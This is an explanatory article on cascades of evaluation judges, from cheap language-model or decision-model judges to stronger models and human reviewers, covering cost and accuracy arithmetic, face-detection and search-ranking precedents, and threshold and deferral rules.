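# Cascades from cheap language model judges to stronger models and human reviewers

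## What a judge cascade is, and how its costs and errors add up

A judge cascade grades large numbers of cases using several judges that differ widely in price. A cheap model, the first-stage judge, judges every case. If its confidence is high, the cascade accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the cascade escalates the case, passing it to a stronger and more expensive model, the fallback judge, and then to people if it is still in doubt. The aim is to keep most of the accuracy of the expensive judges while paying them for a fraction of the work.

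The cases are mostly outputs of AI systems, such as a chatbot's reply or a piece of code. Developers grade them to compare models on benchmarks (standard tests) and to produce the rewards that steer a model's training. This takes many verdicts. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count 48,562 separate pass/fail criteria in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical chat cases. Grading a model on HealthBench once takes at least that many verdicts, and every new version of the model has to be graded again.

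### What a judge does

The usual automatic judge is a large language model, a system that writes text in response to instructions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice LLM-as-a-judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

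Verdicts come in a few forms. A pairwise preference names the better of two replies to the same question. A pass/fail verdict concerns a single criterion, for example that a reply contains no commas. A score puts the reply on an ordered scale, such as 4 out of 5 for clarity. A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, and each criterion can be judged pass/fail or scored. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favour their own output much more strongly in pairwise comparisons than in the other formats.

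A verdict counts as right when it matches a reference label, which usually comes from people and is often the majority verdict of several raters. A single human reviewer can disagree with that majority, so the human stage at the end of a cascade has an error rate, like every other stage.

Some cheap judges write no text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) define a decision model as a classifier that answers a question about a structured input with probabilities over a fixed set of permitted answers. TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider are two examples, and both handle yes/no questions, choices among labels and levels on a scale. Asked whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor, such a model returns only probabilities, such as "yes 0.93, no 0.07".

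A cascade is worth considering because of the price gap between judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a price per 1,000 judgments of $0.044 for Jev and $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a ratio of 277. Against the cheaper language models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, the ratio ranged from 16 to 357, depending on the pair of judges and how they posed the questions.

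### Confidence, thresholds and two ways to measure them

Confidence is a number that a judge attaches to its verdict, meant to express how likely the verdict is to be right. For judges that return probabilities, Li and colleagues take the largest one, so "yes 0.93, no 0.07" is a yes with confidence 0.93. A verdict stands if its confidence is at or above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, this verdict stands, but a case judged with confidence 0.85 goes to the next judge. Any rule that decides which verdicts stand and which cases move on is a deferral rule, and a threshold is the simplest kind. Operators usually choose the threshold using a small sample of cases with known labels.

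Confidence has no standard definition, so a threshold copied from one system to another can lead to different decisions. For ranking yes/no answers, Rao and Callison-Burch use 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of yes. With this formula, a probability of 0.93 gives a confidence of 0.86. At a threshold of 0.9, that verdict escalates, whereas it would stand if the probability itself were used as the confidence.

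Coverage is the share of all cases that get a final verdict from one of the models. If 100 of 1,000 cases go to human reviewers or get no verdict, coverage is 90%.

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a calibrated judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right when its confidence in each is 0.8. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a judge's three right verdicts have confidences 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6, and its two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The right verdict has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong verdict (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence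 ranks right verdicts above wrong ones no better than chance. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC for Jev of 0.88 on ordinary preference pairs and 0.73 on pairs that depend on difficult reasoning or code.

People often confuse calibration with ranking, and a cascade depends far more on ranking. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) shows why with a small example. A cheap model is right on 90% of requests, and every request has the same predicted probability of success, 0.90. These predictions are perfectly calibrated but useless for routing, because they don't distinguish the 10% of requests that need help from the rest. If the expensive model is right on 99% of requests and the target is 98%, the operator has to send 88.9% of requests, chosen at random, to the expensive model. At a price ratio of 25 to 1, this reduces the bill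 by a factor of only 1.12 compared with using the expensive model for everything. In a cascade, the factor would be about 1.08, because the operator also pays for the cheap model on every escalated request.

A badly calibrated judge can still separate right verdicts from wrong ones. If a judge gives all its right verdicts a confidence of 0.60 and all its wrong ones 0.55, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.58 separates the two groups without error. Calibration becomes important when an operator wants the threshold to guarantee a level of accuracy, so that at least 90% of the verdicts accepted at a threshold of 0.9 are right.

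### One case through three stages

In an invented example, a user describes chest pain to a health chatbot, which replies that it would be sensible to "see someone soon". The criterion is whether the reply tells the user to seek urgent care. The first-stage judge, a decision model, returns yes at 0.58 and no at 0.42. Its threshold is 0.9, so the case escalates to the fallback judge, a large language model that receives the same conversation and criterion. It returns no with confidence 0.72, below its own threshold of 0.8, so the case escalates again to a human reviewer. The reviewer decides that "soon" falls short of urgent and records a fail as the final verdict. If the chatbot had written "call an ambulance now", the first-stage judge might have returned yes at 0.99, and the case would have ended there at the lowest cost.

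In this walk-through, the fallback judge does not receive the first judge's verdict. Li and colleagues built their cascade the same way. Including the verdict would give the fallback judge more information, but its errors would then depend on the first judge's errors.

Cascades of language models go back to *FrugalGPT* (2023) by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. In one example, the cascade accepts an answer from the small model GPT-J if the answer's score is above 0.96. Otherwise it tries a second model with a threshold of 0.37, and it calls GPT-4 if that model's answer also scores too low.

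### Routers, juries and abstaining judges

Three other arrangements also combine judges or limit what they decide, and it is easy to confuse them with a cascade.

A router picks one judge for each case before any judge has returned a verdict. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish a router, which makes a single decision from the query, from a cascade, which runs a small model first and escalates if the result looks insufficient. A router might send the chest-pain case straight to the strong judge because medical cases tend to be hard. It uses only one judge per case, but it has to predict difficulty before any judge has attempted the case. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, find that a router's success depends on accurate estimates of quality made before the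 answer, while a cascade's depends on estimates made after it. They also point out that a router cannot revise its choice and an ordinary cascade cannot skip a stage.

In a jury, every judge votes on every case, so each case costs the sum of the judges' prices, however easy it is. In the common form, described in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three or more judges decide yes/no questions by majority vote or average their scores. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed panels of smaller models in place of one large judge and reported better results at less than a seventh of the price. The case for juries has weakened since. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent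 votes. On one of the paper's three datasets, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

A single abstaining judge leaves a case undecided when its confidence is below the threshold. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) call this selective evaluation and chain several such judges together, so that a case stays undecided only if every judge abstains. On one set of chatbot conversations, their chain of three models settled 79.1% of the cases, with more than 80% human agreement on those, and left the rest undecided. A cascade that ends with people leaves no case undecided, but it adds the cost of human review at the last stage.

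### Adding up cost and accuracy

Dekoninck and colleagues take the cost of running a query through a chain of models as the sum of the costs of the models in it. Every case pays for the first stage, and only the escalated ones pay for more. Let c1, c2 and c3 be the cost per case at the three stages. Let e1 be the escalation rate of the first stage, meaning the share of cases reaching it that it passes on, and e2 the escalation rate of the second. The expected cost per case is then

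expected cost = c1 + e1·c2 + e1·e2·c3

The first stage settles a share 1 − e1 of all cases, the second e1·(1 − e2), and people settle e1·e2. Overall accuracy is the sum over stages of the share settled times the accuracy on that share. With a1, a2 and a3 for those accuracies,

accuracy = (1 − e1)·a1 + e1·(1 − e2)·a2 + e1·e2·a3

A hypothetical example illustrates both formulas. Out of 1,000 cases, a small judge decides 700 and escalates 300 to a strong judge. The strong judge decides 200 of those and escalates the remaining 100 to human reviewers. The escalation rates are therefore 0.3 for the small judge and 1/3 for the strong judge.

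| Stage | Cases reaching it | Cost per case | Total cost | Cases settled | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 665 (95%) | 35 |
| Strong judge | 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 200 | 170 (85%) | 30 |
| People | 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 10 |
| Whole cascade | | | 231,000 | 1,000 | 925 (92.5%) | 75 |

The cascade costs about 88% less than having people judge every case, which would cost 2,000,000, but more than twice as much as using the strong judge alone, which would cost 100,000. Giving only one of these comparisons would mislead readers.

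People see a tenth of the cases but account for 87% of the cost. If the strong judge settled all 300 escalated cases instead, the total would be 31,000. To cost less than the strong judge alone, at 100,000, this cascade could send at most 34 of the 1,000 cases to people. Making the small judge cheaper would hardly reduce the total, since the first stage accounts for less than half a percent of it.

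The cascade costs 131,000 units more than the strong judge alone. Whether it is also more accurate depends on the strong judge's accuracy on all 1,000 cases, which the table does not give. If that accuracy is 90%, the cascade gets 25 more cases right, at 5,240 extra units each. If it is 93%, the cascade costs more and gets fewer cases right. The 85% in the table can't be used as an estimate for all 1,000 cases because it covers only the 200 that the small judge flagged as doubtful, which are probably harder than average. Similarly, the small judge's 95% applies only to the cases it kept.

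Of the 75 wrong verdicts, 35 are confident errors by the small judge at the first stage, meaning wrong verdicts with a confidence above the threshold. These cases never reach a later judge or reviewer, so the cascade's accuracy could not exceed 96.5% even if the strong judge and the reviewers were perfect. Compared with sending every case to the strong judge, the first stage changes results only on the 700 cases it keeps. If the strong judge would get 97% of those right, accepting the small judge's verdicts saves 70,000 units and results in 14 fewer right verdicts.

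In the cost formula, c2 and c3 must be the average costs of the cases that reach those stages, because hard cases are often longer and so cost more. In a two-model example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the expensive model's price is 25 times the cheap model's, and 2% of requests go to the expensive model. Ignoring differences in length, this reduces costs by a factor of 16.9. If those 2% are a hundred times as long as the others, the factor drops to 1.46.

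### The four premises

The case for a cascade depends on four premises. The table shows how much each one matters, using one more invented number. We assume that if the small judge had decided the 300 cases it escalated, it would have got half of them right, making its accuracy on all 1,000 cases 81.5%.

1. The cheap judge is right on most cases. Otherwise there is little it can safely keep. If it escalated 90% of cases instead of 30%, and the strong judge still passed on a third of what it received, the cost per case would rise from 231 to 691.

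2. The cheap judge is unsure where it is wrong. If its confidence had no connection with its errors, the 700 cases it kept would be no better than a random sample, with about 130 errors among them instead of 35.

3. The next judge is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch state this as a requirement for any cascade. A case that both judges get wrong is a shared error, and escalating it costs money without repairing anything. If the strong judge and the reviewers merely repeated the small judge's verdicts on the 300 escalated cases, accuracy would stay at 81.5%, at 231 times the small judge's price.

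4. The errors left behind are tolerable. This depends on which cases they are as much as on how many. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99% of requests and whose failures all fall on a single type of question about interactions between medicines, where it is wrong every time. An average of 99% would pass most quality targets, and everyone who asked that question would get a wrong answer.

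## Earlier cascades in face detection and web search

Computer vision researchers were using cascades in 2001 to find faces in photographs, and search engines use them to rank web pages. Both fields, like anyone who grades AI outputs in bulk, had far too many cases to run the best available model on each one. An early stage in these cascades can only reject a case or pass it to the next stage, while an early stage in a judge cascade can also approve it.

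### The Viola–Jones face detector

Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, built a face detector that could process 15 small images per second on an ordinary computer of the time. The detector scans each image with a window of 24 by 24 pixels, then repeats the scan with windows 1.25 times as large, and so on, deciding at each position whether the window contains a face. A test set of 130 photographs produced about 75 million windows but contained only 507 faces. Since almost all windows contain no face, the detector's speed depends on how much computation it needs to reject a window.

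The detector's basic measurement, called a feature, is the difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. One of the first features compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, because the eye region is often darker. Each stage of the cascade is a weighted vote of such features. The detector rejects any window whose vote falls below the stage's threshold and does no further work on it. Other windows go on to the next stage. Later stages generally use more features, with one in the first stage, ten in the second, and 25 each in the third and fourth. Only a window that passes every stage counts as a face.

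The training method AdaBoost picks the features and their weights. It adds one feature at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier features got wrong. Its default threshold keeps the total number of errors low. Viola and Jones lowered this threshold until a stage missed almost no faces, accepting more false alarms as a result. In one test, a two-feature classifier that takes about 60 processor instructions kept every face in a validation set and rejected 60% of the windows without faces.

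The full detector has 38 stages and 6,061 features. On the test photographs it evaluated an average of 10 features per window, because the first two stages rejected a large majority of the windows. Viola and Jones found it about 15 times faster than the detector of Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, which was probably the fastest at the time.

Each later stage is trained on the mistakes of the earlier ones. Viola and Jones ran the cascade built so far over 9,544 images that people had checked and found to contain no faces. Any window that passed was a false positive, and up to 10,000 of these became the non-face examples for the next stage. The task therefore gets harder at each stage. The non-face windows that reach stage 20 look enough like faces to have passed 19 earlier stages, so stage 20 needs more features to tell them from real faces.

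In *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004), a longer journal version of their paper, Viola and Jones compared a single classifier of 200 features with a cascade of ten stages of 20 features each. The cascade was about as accurate and almost ten times faster.

### The product rule

The journal version also states how the error rates of the stages combine. Let d1 be the share of faces that the first stage lets through, d2 the share of the remaining faces that the second lets through, and so on, with f1, f2 and so on for the windows without a face. For a cascade of K stages,

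detection rate = d1 × d2 × … × dK

false-positive rate = f1 × f2 × … × fK

Each rate covers only the windows that reach that stage, so the rule holds exactly even if the stages tend to make the same mistakes.

Viola and Jones give the example of a ten-stage cascade in which each stage keeps 99% of faces and lets through 30% of everything else. One such stage would be useless as a detector on its own, but all ten together keep about 90% of faces (0.99 to the tenth power) and let through only about six in a million non-face windows (0.30 to the tenth power).

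At that rate, 75 million windows would still produce about 440 false detections, or three to four per photograph. The cascade would also lose about 49 of the 507 faces, if we count one window per face. Small losses at each stage compound, so if each stage kept 95% of the faces instead of 99%, the ten stages together would keep only 60%.

A later stage can't recover a face that an earlier stage has rejected. Viola and Jones encountered this limit when they measured how many faces their detector found at different numbers of false detections. Loosening the final stage raised the detection rate only to the level that the previous 37 stages allowed, so they had to remove stages to raise it further. Their detector found 76.1% of the faces with 10 false detections on the whole test set, and 93.9% with 167.

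### Ranking web pages in stages

A search engine has to pick a few results from a very large collection in very little time. It therefore scores many documents with a fast method, such as counting matching words, and runs slower rankers only on the best candidates.

The designer of such a cascade has to choose the number of stages, the features in each and the thresholds. Viola and Jones called finding the best combination "a tremendously difficult problem". They set target rates for each stage and added features until the stage met them. Wang, Lin and Metzler (2011), in *A Cascade Ranking Model for Efficient Ranked Retrieval*, instead trained a cascade of increasingly complex ranking functions by directly optimising the trade-off between the quality of the results and the computation needed to produce them. Their algorithm can therefore choose a weaker, faster feature over one that improves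 the ranking slightly but takes long to compute. Later work has applied the same idea to the thresholds of judge cascades.

Wang and colleagues reported that their cascades were faster than comparable rankers and returned better results. The University of Waterloo's *A Hadoop toolkit for web-scale information retrieval research* lists the paper's scores on three web collections in NDCG, a measure between 0 and 1 of how well a ranked list puts the most relevant items at the top. The cascade scored 0.3560, 0.4744 and 0.3060, while AdaRank, an earlier ranker, scored 0.3549, 0.4737 and 0.3094. These scores are nearly equal, so the main argument for the cascade is its speed.

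An early exit applies the same principle inside a single model. Many search rankers score a document by adding up the outputs of a large number of decision trees. In *Learning early exit strategies for additive ranking ensembles*, Nardini, Perego and Trani (2021) interrupt this sum after a limited number of trees. A small classifier then predicts whether the document still has a chance of reaching the top results, and drops it if not. This made scoring three times faster on one dataset with no loss in the quality of the top ten results, and more than five times faster on another with a loss below 0.05%.

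Later systems use the same design with neural networks. *Cost efficiency trade offs for neural cascade rankers in web search* describes a system with two networks of the same type. The first scores every document using features that take little computation to extract, and the second scores only the top candidates using all the features.

In 2026 the WorkRB Challenge showed how much such a system depends on its first stage. Entrants had to rank the 13,939 skills in ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of skills and occupations, by their relevance to a short text, usually a sentence from a job advertisement. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) reports that at least 27 of the 33 systems with adequate documentation first retrieved a shortlist and then reranked it. The winner scored 0.846 on NDCG over the top 100 skills. Another entrant used a reranker with 35 billion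 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to reorder a shortlist from BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. This scored 0.289, only 0.065 more than BM25 alone. A single model with 110 million parameters and no reranker scored 0.629. The large reranker could only reorder the candidates it received from BM25, and most of the relevant skills were not among them.

### One-sided and two-sided cascades

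The face detector and the search rankers are one-sided cascades. Their early stages can reject a case permanently, but every case they pass is checked again. Wrongly passing a case only adds a little computing, but a wrong rejection cannot be corrected later, so the designer sets the early thresholds to reject almost nothing valuable.

In most judge cascades, the first-stage judge can pass or fail a case without escalating it, so false passes and false fails can both become final at that stage.

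Accepting this risk lowers costs. In an invented example, a judge grades 1,000 replies, half of which meet a criterion, and is confident about 60% of each half. It settles 300 cases and escalates 700 if it may settle only fails, but settles 600 and escalates 400 if it may also settle passes. Even a perfect judge that could settle only fails would have to escalate the 500 replies that meet the criterion. This limit hardly matters for a face detector, because nearly every window it checks contains no face.

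If 5% of the settled verdicts are wrong, the one-sided version makes 15 errors final, all of them good replies marked as fails. The two-sided version makes 30 errors final, including bad replies marked as passes. Adding stages doesn't correct these errors, and in a two-sided cascade the confident errors of each stage add up. In the face detector, the number of false alarms falls with each stage because every surviving window goes through another test.

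An operator can also make a judge cascade one-sided on purpose. Suppose the cascade checks whether medical replies are safe, and passing a dangerous reply is much worse than failing a harmless one. The operator could accept the first judge's fails as final and send every reply it passes to a stronger judge. This would cost more, but no dangerous reply could pass unless the stronger judge also passed it.

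### What carries over to judges

Putting the cheap judges first makes sense too, but the savings will be smaller than in face detection. The face detector could average 10 features per window only because faces are so rare. If half of the windows contained a face, nearly half of all windows would have to go through all 6,061 features, and the average would be around 3,000. Viola and Jones recommend the design specifically for tasks where one answer is much more common than the other in a related paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*. Searching a chatbot's logs for rare dangerous replies is such a task, but grading replies against a rubric usually isn't, because passes and fails are both common.

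Training on survivors carries over to judge cascades in part. The fallback judge also gets the harder cases, so the operator should measure its accuracy and set its threshold on those. But this judge is typically a general-purpose language model that nobody has trained on the first judge's mistakes. The face detector's training procedure makes each stage good at the cases that earlier stages get wrong. In a judge cascade, this is an assumption (the third premise), and the operator has to check whether it is true.

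The shortage of labels is a bigger obstacle. People labelled about 350 million windows, some 37,000 per image, by confirming that 9,544 images contained no faces. If each stage let through 30% of the windows it received, about 2,000 would remain after ten stages to train the next one. Each rubric verdict, however, needs its own human label. An operator who starts with 500 labelled cases and escalates 30% at each stage has 150 left for the second stage and 45 for the third, which is very few for choosing a threshold.

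A language model judge's task also keeps changing. Faces look much the same from one year to the next, so it was reasonable to use weeks of computing time to train one detector. Even so, Viola and Jones found that their detector became unreliable on faces tilted by more than about 15 degrees and usually failed when the eyes were covered. Those faces differed from the upright, uncovered ones in its training set. Judges get a new kind of input whenever a developer releases a new model or rewrites a rubric, so thresholds chosen on last year's replies may not suit this year's.

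### Yes/no gates with language model judges

Some language model judges work as one-sided gates. This is easiest on an ordered scale, where each gate can test whether a case deserves a higher grade than its current one.

The organisers of the WorkRB Challenge needed grades from 0 to 4 for millions of text-skill pairs. Veys and colleagues split the grade into four yes/no questions, and the first "no" determines the grade. They illustrate the questions with an engineering job advertisement for which human annotators had chosen the skill "use CADD software" (computer-aided design and drafting).

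1. Is the skill from the same broad occupational domain? If not, the grade is 0. "Design hair style" fails here, although it shares the word "design" with the advertisement.
2. Does the text mention or directly imply the activity? If not, the grade is 1. "Test materials" is engineering work, but the advertisement doesn't ask for it.
3. Is the skill specific enough to be central to the text, without being a mere sub-step? If not, the grade is 2. "Use ICT systems" is true of this job and thousands of others.
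4. Does the skill mean the same as one that human annotators had already chosen? If not, the grade is 3, as for "design engineering components". If so, the grade is 4, as for "use CAD software".

The same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, answered all four questions, so this cascade divides up the grading question instead of moving from a cheap judge to an expensive one. To test whether the division helped, Veys and colleagues also asked the model for the whole grade in a single call. They compared both methods with a human expert, who had not seen the model's grades, on 280 pairs. The gates were off by 0.53 grades on average, and the two versions of the single call by 0.65 and 0.68. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for the gates and 0.62 and 0.63 for the single calls, though the difference between 0.69 and 0.63 was not statistically significant.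 The gates can take up to four calls per pair instead of one, but more than 99% of the pairs stopped at the first or second gate.

For the final test labels, the organisers added a second juror, a smaller model from a different family. It answered questions 3 and 4 again for the pairs that had passed the first two gates. A pair kept its grade only if both jurors agreed, so the second juror could only lower grades. It re-examined 31,557 pairs and lowered the grades of 6,449, about one in five. This took 46,000 extra calls, about 1% of the original number, because the early gates had already filtered out nearly all of the roughly 3.7 million pairs.

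How much the second juror improved the labels is less clear. An earlier set of labels, made with one juror, agreed almost as well with an outside model's grades (a kappa of 0.68, against 0.73 for the later set). The organisers also rewrote the prompt for question 3 between the two sets, which could explain part of the difference. The demotions did go in a sensible direction, since even with the second juror the cascade graded 29% of the 280 pairs higher than the human expert did, and 12% lower.

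A juror that can only lower grades cannot correct those that are too low. The expert confirmed only 85% of the zeros in the sample, and the second juror had never seen the pairs graded 0. Other mistakes happened before the first gate. To save calls, the organisers had a cheap retrieval model select 2,000 candidate skills for each query and gave the rest a grade of 0 by default. This selection kept 96.6% of the skills that human annotators had chosen. For the query "java reactis web-services", the model ranked Java programming 3,681st, so it was left out. The organisers used the human labels to restore the skills that the annotators had chosen, but a relevant skill that no annotator had chosen stayed at 0.

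Schnabel, Trippas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment*, also used a gate to save money. They graded 22,327 pairs of a search query and a text passage on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). In the first stage, a model judged only whether the passage was relevant, and passages judged irrelevant got a final grade of 0. A second call graded the rest. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini.

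| First stage | Second stage | Price per million input tokens | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full scale | none | $5.00 | 0.296 | 0.408 |
| Mini, full scale | none | $0.15 | 0.254 | 0.359 |
| Mini, yes/no | Mini, full scale | $0.21 | 0.281 | 0.425 |
| Mini, yes/no | GPT-4o, full scale | $2.05 | 0.295 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no | GPT-4o, full scale | $6.57 | 0.280 | 0.452 |
| Mini, full scale | GPT-4o, full scale | $2.87 | 0.260 | 0.367 |

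Both measures compare the models' grades with those of human assessors. This kappa counts all wrong grades equally, while Krippendorff's alpha penalises small errors less than large ones. On alpha, two calls to the cheap model beat GPT-4o at about 4% of the price. On kappa, no pipeline beat GPT-4o used alone, so whether the claim in the paper's title holds depends on the measure. The abstract gives the improvement from 0.408 to 0.452 as 9.7%, but it is 10.8% of the starting value.

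The last row of the table suggests that the yes/no question matters more than the second model. Adding GPT-4o behind the cheap model raised alpha by only 0.008 when both stages used the full scale. The same pair of models raised it by 0.087, at a lower price, when the first stage used a yes/no question.

The gate also loses many relevant passages. The prices imply that it let through 38% of the pairs, the same share that human assessors had graded above 0, but its yes/no agreement with the assessors was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.437. The gate and the assessors therefore disagreed on about a quarter of all pairs, and the gate rejected about a third of the passages that the assessors had graded above 0, a loss that would make a face detector useless. Around half of those passages had the lowest such grade, for text that is related to the query but doesn't answer it, so many of the losses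 may be minor.

Viola and Jones avoided such losses by lowering the threshold of each stage. A language model that returns only yes or no has no threshold to lower, so the operator can only reword the question. Veys and colleagues reworded their third gate when it turned out too strict, telling the model to treat it as "a filter, not a hurdle". A decision model gives the operator more control because it returns probabilities. For example, its gate could reject a passage only when the probability of relevance is below 0.05 and pass on the rest.

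## When a case should be passed on

The oldest way to choose a threshold is to base it on how serious a mistake would be. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. These systems make fewer errors when they reject more inputs, and Chow worked out which inputs to reject for the best trade-off between errors and rejections.

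### Chow's rule

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the version of Chow's rule that sets one penalty for a wrong answer and another for a rejection. The system should reject an input when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for rejecting.

In a judge cascade, rejecting a case means escalating it. Let v be the cost of accepting a wrong verdict, c2 the price of the fallback judge, and p1 the chance that the first-stage judge is right on this case. Accepting the verdict costs v(1 − p1) on average, so the rule is to escalate when

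v(1 − p1) > c2, or equivalently p1 < 1 − c2/v

If a wrong verdict costs 10 cents and the fallback judge costs 1.2 cents, the threshold is 0.88. The threshold rises to 0.988 if a wrong verdict costs a dollar, and falls to 0.4 if it costs 2 cents. At 0.4, a yes/no judge never escalates, because the more probable of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

This calculation counts the fallback judge's price but not its mistakes, so it assumes that the fallback judge is always right. The rule still works under the weaker assumption that the fallback judge is equally good on every case. If it is wrong 5% of the time on every kind of case, escalating costs 1.2 cents plus an expected 0.5 cents for its errors, and the threshold moves from 0.88 to 0.83. The operator still needs only p1, unless the fallback judge is much better on some cases than on others.

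### The expected-gain rule

Let p2 be the chance that the fallback judge is right on this particular case. Accepting the first verdict costs v(1 − p1) on average, and escalating costs c2 + v(1 − p2). Escalating is cheaper when

v(p2 − p1) > c2

The left side is the expected gain from a second verdict. It depends on the difference between the two judges, so a low p1 alone does not justify escalation. The table applies the rule to three invented cases, again with v at 10 cents and c2 at 1.2 cents.

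| Case | p1 | p2 | Expected gain | Gain minus price | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a proof with a subtle slip | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3.0 cents | +1.8 cents | Escalate |
| B: whether a reply is "warm enough" | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.5 cents | −1.7 cents | Accept |
| C: a long calculation | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.4 cents | +0.2 cents | Escalate |

The first-stage judge has the same confidence in cases A and B, so no rule based on confidence alone can treat them differently. Case C is a bigger problem for a threshold rule, because any threshold high enough to escalate C also escalates B. Chow's rule, with its threshold of 0.88, escalates all three.

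The better rule is hard to apply because nobody knows p2 before paying for the second verdict. An operator can estimate p2 from past cases, or ignore it and hope that p1 is a good enough guide.

### When confidence is enough

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) examines when ignoring p2 does no harm. It proves that no deferral rule can do better than escalating when p2 − p1 exceeds a fixed cost, which is the rule above with both sides divided by v. It also shows that the loss from a wrong decision equals the case's distance from break-even. Escalating case B wastes 1.7 cents, while accepting case C wastes only 0.2 cents. A crude rule can therefore do well if most of its mistakes are on cases near break-even.

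Their main result is that escalating cases in order of p1, lowest first, gives the best possible accuracy at every escalation rate if sorting by p1 − p2 would produce the same order. The three cases above fail this condition because B has one of the lowest values of p1 but should be the last to escalate.

The condition holds if p2 is the same for every case, the assumption that made Chow's rule work. It can also hold when the fallback judge is less accurate on the same cases as the first judge. If p2 falls by one point whenever p1 falls by two, passing on the cases with the lowest p1 still gains the most, although the gain is smaller than with a constant p2. These results also assume that p1 is the first judge's true chance of being right, and a judge's stated confidence only estimates that chance.

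Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations where confidence fails, and tested each one on image classifiers:

- **A specialist fallback.** A small general classifier passed images to a larger one trained on every dog picture in the collection but only some of the other pictures. With all the other pictures included, confidence worked about as well as a rule that also used the second model's confidence. With only 4% or 2% of them, confidence sent many non-dog images to a model that was bad at them.
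- **Noisy labels.** The researchers gave random labels to the training images in up to 25 of 100 classes. Both models were then reduced to guessing on those classes. The first model's confidence was low there, so the cascade paid for second guesses that were no better.
- **A shift in the data.** They trained both models with 500 images for some classes and 50 for the rest, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the first model's confidence did not reflect this.

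In all three situations, a learned rule did better over a range of escalation rates. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the gain from escalating using only the first model's probabilities, so it could decide on a case without running the second model. However, when the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the other pictures, the difference between the two models became harder to predict, and the network failed on new cases despite fitting its training cases well.

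Noisy labels and shifting data are common in judging, but a general-purpose language model is less likely to be as narrow as the dog specialist. The remedy is harder to apply to a yes/no judge because the judge returns effectively one number. An image classifier with 100 classes returns 100 probabilities, and their pattern can show that a picture is probably of a dog. A rule trained only on the judge's number can learn little more than separate thresholds for yes and no, so it needs other information, such as the wording of the criterion.

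### When both judges find the same cases hard

In a later paper, *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) study a cheap language model followed by an expensive one that can also make mistakes. If the expensive model were perfect, escalating more cases could only reduce errors, so the cheapest policy would be the lowest threshold that meets the error target. They prove that this threshold is still optimal when the second model is fallible, but escalating more cases can then add errors. For example, if the second model is wrong on 10% of cases, escalating a case where the first has a 5% chance of error increases errors on average.

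Charalampakos and colleagues get this result by assuming that the two models' errors are independent, so the second model has the same error rate at every level of the first model's confidence. Confidence was already known to suffice in that situation. The proof does not cover judges that tend to err on the same cases.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, covers them with an exact formula. It compares escalating the least confident cases with escalating the same number at random, and averages the difference in accuracy over all escalation rates. For two models,

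average gain = r1(1 − r1)(A1 − ½) − r2(1 − r2)(A2 − ½)

Here r1 and r2 are the two models' accuracies on all cases. A1 is the AUROC of the first model's confidence as a predictor of its own correctness, and A2 is the AUROC of the same confidence as a predictor of the second model's correctness. A high A2 means the first model tends to be unsure on the cases the second model gets wrong, which reduces the gain.

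Suppose the first model is right on 80% of cases, the second is right on 90%, and the first model's AUROC for its own errors (A1) is 0.8. If the first model's confidence is unrelated to the second model's errors (A2 = 0.5), the average gain is 4.8 percentage points. The gain falls to 2.1 points if A2 is 0.8, and to less than one point if A2 is 0.95. Papers usually report A1, which is the same in all three examples.

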